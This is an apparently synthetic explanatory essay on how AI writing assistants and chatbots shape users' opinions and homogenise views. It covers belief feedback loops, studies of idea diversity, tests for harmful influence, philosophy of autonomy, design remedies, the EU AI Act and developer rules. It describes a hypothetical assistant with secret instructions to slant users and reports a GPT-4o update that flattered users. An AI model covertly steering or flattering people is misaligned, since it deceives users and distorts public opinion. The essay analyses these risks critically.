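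Suppose there are n people. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂. Confidence that starts with the AI passes through all n people and returns multiplied by:

n × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and new observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows, and at 1.1 one unit of confidence becomes about 117 units after 50 trips round the loop. New observations arrive at a steady rate, but the echoes of the earliest ones have had longer to grow and soon outweigh them. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1.

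The weights would probably shrink as the group grew, so even a billion users might not make lock-in inevitable. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/n and the number would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then happen only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

Also, the result proves only that the group won't settle on exactly the right number, so its "false" answer could still be close. The model assumes that people make independent mistakes, and in a large group most of these would cancel out, but a mistake that many people share would not.

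The researchers also ran simulations with 100 characters, each played by a small language model. The characters discussed subjects such as population decline with an "authority" that had learned its views from them. Their opinions always converged near one extreme or the other. But the researchers told the characters how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from outside. The results may also reflect how language models respond to instructions more than how people change their minds.

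For real-world evidence, the team analysed about 838,000 conversations from a website that offered access to OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over about a year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

The trend in variety turned downward after each of the three model updates Qiu and colleagues could study, although some other measures gave unclear results. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The updated models had learned from newer human data, which fits the theory. But an update also changes what a model does well, and that perhaps changes what people use it for. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety fell and call the evidence preliminary.

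People may trust more capable systems more, which would strengthen this loop. But a model that can run experiments, check calculations or search original records has evidence that doesn't come from its users' opinions, which could break the loop on factual questions. Experiments can't fully settle questions that depend partly on what people value, such as whether ten-year-olds should sit a yearly test. If an AI learned its answer to that question from parents who had already asked an AI, it might treat their repeated answers as independent agreement.

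## When is such influence harmful, and what can limit it?

Helen could have asked a friend instead of a chatbot to read her comment. The friend might have suggested a better phrase, talked her out of a weak argument or told her that she was overreacting about her son. Teachers, editors and friends shape what people think and write all the time, often for the better, so an AI isn't harmful merely because it does the same.

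Several tests could separate harmful influence from ordinary influence. A writing assistant with a hidden slant fails most of them. A popular tool that makes its users' writing more alike is harder to judge, because each user may be better off with it.

### Five tests and three tools

Suppose one AI assistant has secret instructions to favour school testing. Another tool corrects the English in Rosa's email to her child's teacher, and she reads the result before sending it. A third, a popular assistant, has no secret instructions, but it offers thousands of parents much the same arguments and wording.

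| Test | Slanted assistant | Rosa's polished email | Popular assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bypass the user's reasoning? | Partly, by controlling which arguments come up | No, if she understands the changes | Sometimes, when people accept text without thinking |
| Does it have a hidden purpose? | Yes | No | No |
| Would the user object on reflection? | Probably | Only if it changed her meaning | Probably not |
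| Does it remove alternatives? | Yes, by leaving out opposing arguments | No | Yes, for the group more than for any one user |
| Does the influence come from a few providers? | It depends how many people use it | This hardly matters for one email | Yes |

Subliminal images are the standard example of influence that bypasses reason, because nobody can weigh a message they haven't consciously seen. The slanted assistant is a less clear case, because its users read real arguments and could reject them, but they couldn't see which arguments it had left out. A one-sided friend also leaves out arguments, so asking whether influence bypasses reason is little help on its own in deciding whether it is harmful.

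A hidden purpose is a better sign that influence is harmful. If the friend works for a company that sells tests, she can say so, and Helen can take it into account. Disclosure may not be enough to protect Helen, though, because warnings about bias did not reduce the attitude shift in the 2026 writing experiments.

The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin linked autonomy to whether people endorse their own desires when they reflect on them. But successful persuasion can produce that endorsement, so a parent whose opinion the slanted assistant has changed may sincerely stand by the new one. It is more useful to ask whether she would accept how she came to hold it. Rosa would probably be happy for anyone to know that software had corrected her grammar, while few people would welcome an assistant with secret instructions to sway them.

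Welzel and Vincent (2026) suggest more specific warning signs in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. They think taking on an AI's wording or ideas becomes a concern if the writer doesn't know how much they have taken, if doing so defeats the purpose of the task (as in an exam), or if the text misrepresents the writer's views.

All of these questions are about one user at a time. The effect of having only a few providers appears when we add the users up. Suppose 1,000 parents each get help from a different friend, and the friends' slants on testing are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the slants cancel out, so the typical size of the average slant is:

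10 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.3 points

If all 1,000 parents use one assistant, with a slant drawn from the same range, its slant doesn't average out and the typical distortion is 10 points. Each parent's help is no more slanted than a friend's would be, but the education authority gets a much more distorted picture of parents' views. Four equally popular assistants would halve the distortion to 5 points, provided their slants were unrelated. Models from different companies often give similar answers, so the benefit could be smaller.

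### Mill on individuality

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that individuality is part of a good life as well as a means to one. He thought people use their judgement only when they make choices, and that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use. In his view, someone who lets the world choose their plan of life needs no ability except imitation.

Mill also thought that society benefits from variety, because different "experiments of living" show which ways of life are worth adopting. He worried that people in his time had begun to read, hear and see the same things. By this standard, the popular assistant could do harm even if it improved every comment, since the parents would make fewer of the choices themselves and the authority would hear fewer ideas. *What do we lose through using Generative AI to write?* (Kirton, 2026) similarly argues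 that writing with AI falls back on what people already expect, and that a society that relies on it will therefore stagnate.

But Mill also wanted people to learn from the experience of others and interpret it in their own way. He called it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before. He later wrote that *On Liberty* was more of a joint work with his wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, than anything else he published, and that they had gone over every sentence together several times.

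Help with sentences is therefore compatible with Mill's ideal if the writer still makes the choices. The writers who accepted a suggestion before reading all of it had stopped choosing, at least for that sentence. Someone who asks a chatbot for five objections to her argument and rejects four of them may be making more choices than she would have alone.

Other philosophers doubt that there is an independent self to protect. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, hold that people become who they are through their relationships with parents, friends, colleagues and tools. On this view, influence from an AI is not unusual in itself. They worry that an assistant can act before the person has formed an intention, which they call interception.

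They point out that developers want assistants to act within the user's expectations. Such an assistant would keep offering Helen what her past behaviour suggests, like the agent that always orders her a curry. A human assistant, who has their own life and point of view, might suggest something she'd never have thought of. The paper offers a framework for thinking about these effects but doesn't measure them.

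### Could an AI be part of the user's mind?

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a person's mind can extend beyond the brain. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* explains the idea with their best-known example. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's memory does for her, and is therefore part of his mind.

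They based this on a parity principle, quoted in *Extended active inference*: if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. Clark applied the approach to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts.

On this view, using a chatbot need not make Helen less independent, any more than using a pen does. But the original theory set conditions, which Metacircuits' *Reclaim your extended mind* quotes. Otto consults his notebook constantly, can easily get at the information in it and accepts that information automatically. He also consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

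A chatbot could easily meet the first two conditions. Automatic acceptance is close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, so the same behaviour could make a tool part of someone's mind in Clark and Chalmers's theory and be a warning sign in Shaw and Nave's. Past acceptance explains much of the difference. Otto can safely trust an address he wrote down himself, but a chatbot's new answer about school testing contains claims that Helen has never considered. Her own notes, stored in the chatbot's memory, would be more like Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past acceptance was necessary.

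Ownership is another difference. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* observes that people who extend their minds into phones are extending them into things that companies own, monitor and partly manipulate for their own purposes. Clark and Chalmers' theory implies that secretly changing the address in Otto's notebook would be tampering with his memory. A hidden slant in an assistant that had become part of Helen's thinking would be just as serious. The extended mind view can therefore support stronger protection for users as well as a more relaxed attitude to AI.

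### Does generated text devalue human expression?

In *Losing Our Voice?*, Robbins and Blundell (2025) argue that communication expresses someone's feelings, wishes or opinions. They think a language model has none of these, so its output only resembles communication, and that better technology won't change this. They compare an AI-written apology to a man sending his mother to apologise to his partner because she is better at it, though the mother is at least a person who could be sorry.

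They also expect three effects on society, which people can't escape by avoiding AI themselves:

- Readers will distrust sincere writing because they can't tell who wrote it.
- Human work will lose value when imitations are cheap.
- People will stop trying because the AI sets too high a standard.

One of the two authors has a partner who refuses to use AI and writes her cheesy poems himself. If he came to believe everyone else's poems were better, he might start using AI too, and she would lose something that a more polished poem couldn't replace.

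Robbins and Blundell cite some evidence for distrust. In research by Hohenstein and colleagues, fast, positive AI-suggested replies made people seem closer and more cooperative, but people judged their partners more negatively if they suspected them of secretly using AI. For discouragement, Robbins and Blundell cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance but left them less motivated and more bored when they did similar tasks without it. The evidence for devaluation is weaker and includes a forecast that music workers will lose a quarter of their income.

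Human writing might instead become more valuable, as homemade biscuits did once factories could make perfect ones. Robbins and Blundell reply that AI can imitate flaws too, and that students will soon learn to ask for them.

Robbins and Blundell's claim that generated text isn't communication is strongest when no person is trying to say something through it, as in a dating company founder's suggestion that users' chatbots could go on first dates with each other. The claim is weaker for Rosa's email, because she has something to tell the teacher and has checked that the email conveys it. Robbins and Blundell accept that a person can put enough into an AI's output to make it human expression, but add that the reader won't know whether the person has done so.

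*Against AI Exceptionalism* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2026) defends AI-assisted writing on the grounds that writing exists mainly to inform, argue and entertain. It argues that writers have always depended on teachers, editors and a language they didn't invent, and that doing a calculation by hand doesn't make it better. It also argues that words get their meaning from how a community uses them, regardless of what the writer was thinking.

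The author note credits the essay to ChatGPT 5.4. Readers can still judge the essay's argument, which supports its main point. But no author holds these views and can answer for them later, and according to the note, the model's retirement date is two weeks after publication.

Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* gives a similar reply to the philosopher Daniel Kodsi, who had argued that it matters little who first produced a sentence if it is true or useful. The reply is that academic writing is partly meant to show how well the writer's mind works without help.

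Both sides can be right about different kinds of writing. People generally don't mind who wrote the instructions for a washing machine. The authority wants Helen's comment both for its arguments about testing and as evidence of what parents think. An AI-written argument can serve the first purpose well, but a thousand comments that all began with the same suggestion are poor evidence of what a thousand parents think.

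### What design can do

The simplest measure is to write something before opening the AI. A full draft gives the AI better material, and providing one roughly halved the distortion in the study of UK writers. But drafting first doesn't ensure that writers check the AI's version carefully. Everyone in the study's main experiment wrote their own paragraph before seeing the AI's version, and they still seldom edited the AI's version.

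Nobody has tested whether drafting first prevents an attitude shift. Drafting first also takes time, which matters most to people who would otherwise ask for a complete draft. Users of the sentence-by-sentence assistant in the 2023 experiment would have lost little time by drafting first, since the assistant barely saved them any.

Designers can add steps, known as cognitive forcing functions, that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. For example, the software might make users choose whether to see the AI's suggestion or its level of confidence. Welzel and Vincent report that such steps reduced overreliance in earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues, but often made the software harder to use and users less satisfied. Most research of this kind used questions with a right answer, so the findings may not apply to opinions.

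Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, proposing that several AI agents openly disagree, with one acting as devil's advocate, so that the user has to decide between them. They haven't tested this design. It could be unpopular, because people in the sycophancy experiments enjoyed a questioning chatbot less than an agreeable one and thought the questioning one was biased.

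Designers may not be looking very hard for alternatives. Xu and colleagues used software to classify 1,223 research papers on how people interact with AI. Of the papers from early 2026, 67.3% aimed to make AI easier or more efficient to use, while only 13.1% defended people's control over their own thinking. These percentages depend on how the software classified each paper, and an easy-to-use tool can still leave people in control.

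Making answers easier to check may work better. Welzel and Vincent describe research in which clickable sources helped people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, whereas explanations made them trust both. Another study they cite found that explanations do help when they make checking the AI's answer less work than solving the problem alone. Helen would probably find a link to the relevant page of a study more useful than a paragraph about why the chatbot had chosen that study.

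**Showing the overlap.** Welzel and Vincent also built a writing tool that shows, as people type, how similar their text is to the AI's. They based it on an experiment in which 47 people read a short story and did one task about it with an AI suggestion and another without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and an outline for the creative one. One of their measures compares vocabulary:

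similarity = number of different words in both texts ÷ number of different words in either text

The complete answer raised similarity from 0.104 to 0.128, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two texts used exactly the same words. The outline had no clear effect (0.082 without it and 0.087 with it). In both tasks, the positive or negative tone of people's writing moved towards the AI's, and the suggestions didn't save time. Outlines may leave writers freer, but the two tasks also differed, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the task.

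Only four students tried the live display. One worked to push the bars down, and another noticed a jump after pasting in AI text. A third looked at the panel and decided they "could rely more on" the AI. The trial suggests that writers notice such a display, but it had too few people and no comparison group to show whether the display changes how they write.

A similarity score can also be a poor measure of an AI's influence. The edit that swapped "benefits" and "drawbacks" in a student's essay would barely change a count of shared words. Someone could lower the score by rewording an AI's argument without thinking about whether they agreed with it.

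**Training for variety.** Training a model to vary its answers can make its text less coherent, and users may also like the result less. Suppose people rate three ways of objecting to the tests at 8, 7.5 and 6 out of 10. A model that always suggests the favourite scores 8. One that suggests them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time scores:

0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.65

Each parent gets a slightly less appealing suggestion on average, and the main benefit goes to the education authority, which isn't the company's customer. Reranking had a similar drawback, since writers were less likely to prefer the text it chose.

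### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans certain manipulative systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To fall under the ban, a system has to meet all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
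- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The slanted assistant might meet the first condition, because its instructions are secret and deliberate. The others would be harder to prove. The experiments measured a shift in opinion rather than a decision, and it is hard to say what significant harm follows from one parent's milder view of testing. A regulator would have a better case against an assistant that used the same method to sell bad loans.

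According to the Act's preamble, a provider doesn't have to intend the harm, and common, lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. Much of the advertising in chatbots would therefore probably be allowed.

A separate part of the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. It exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The exemption would probably cover Rosa's email, but it is unclear whether it covers rewrites that keep most of a writer's words while changing how strong their opinion sounds.

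### What developers have promised

Some companies have published rules for their models that go beyond the law. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, says that Claude should influence people only through legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. Under these rules, businesses that build products on Claude can adjust much of its behaviour, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against the users' own interests.

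The constitution says that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code but doesn't want to learn programming. It also warns that because Claude talks to so many people, it could affect society far more by nudging them towards its own views than one person could by doing the same.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says a model should not steer users towards its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. These forms of steering are closer to what happened in the writing experiments than anything in the EU's ban, although the slant in the experiments came from the researchers' instructions, not from the model.

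These documents describe how companies want their models to behave, but the models may not behave that way. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, even though the Model Spec already instructed models not to be sycophantic. Companies can also revise their rules. Even so, a public standard gives outsiders something specific to test a model against.

### Influence that nobody intended

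GPT-4o's accurate summaries of historical events slightly shifted readers' average opinion, although nobody had asked for a political slant. The law hardly covers a case like this, because the summaries used no deceptive technique and made no false statement, and no reader could show a significant loss. The same is true of a popular assistant that makes thousands of comments more alike.

The slant may sometimes come from outside the company. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. State-controlled news could have entered the training data without any developer intending it. The government may have been trying to influence its own citizens, without considering chatbot users abroad.

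The UN General Assembly set up the 40-member panel to assess the science without prescribing policy. The panel warns that the enormous cost of training leading models leaves them under the control of a few organizations, which could make knowledge and culture more uniform. It also describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable", because decisions about training and design affect how persuasive a model is. Developers therefore have some control, but they may not foresee the effects of their decisions, as happened with sycophancy.

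The report concludes that governments should pay more attention to how systems are designed and deployed, and less to individual outputs. This approach suits unintended influence better than a ban on deceptive content, because such a slant may show up only across many conversations. The panel also wants evaluators to test the whole system in use, including its tools and users, instead of the model alone.

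The United Nations panel's evidence is uneven. It cites Gerlich's survey of self-reports to support the claim that cognitive offloading can undermine critical thinking, but the experiments that took the AI away would have been better support.

The panel describes a broader "evidence dilemma", in which governments can act now on incomplete evidence or wait for better evidence and risk being too late. More than 40 types of AI governance measure already exist, from laws to voluntary codes, but they rarely include a check on whether they work in practice.

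Regulators could reduce the dilemma by requiring large providers to run experiments of their own. A company could randomly assign consenting users to different versions of an assistant and survey their opinions afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, it would need roughly this many people in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

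That is a tiny number for a product with a billion users. It would be harder to agree on what to compare the assistant with. If one version makes people slightly more favourable to school testing than another, the experiment can measure the difference but can't show which version is neutral.
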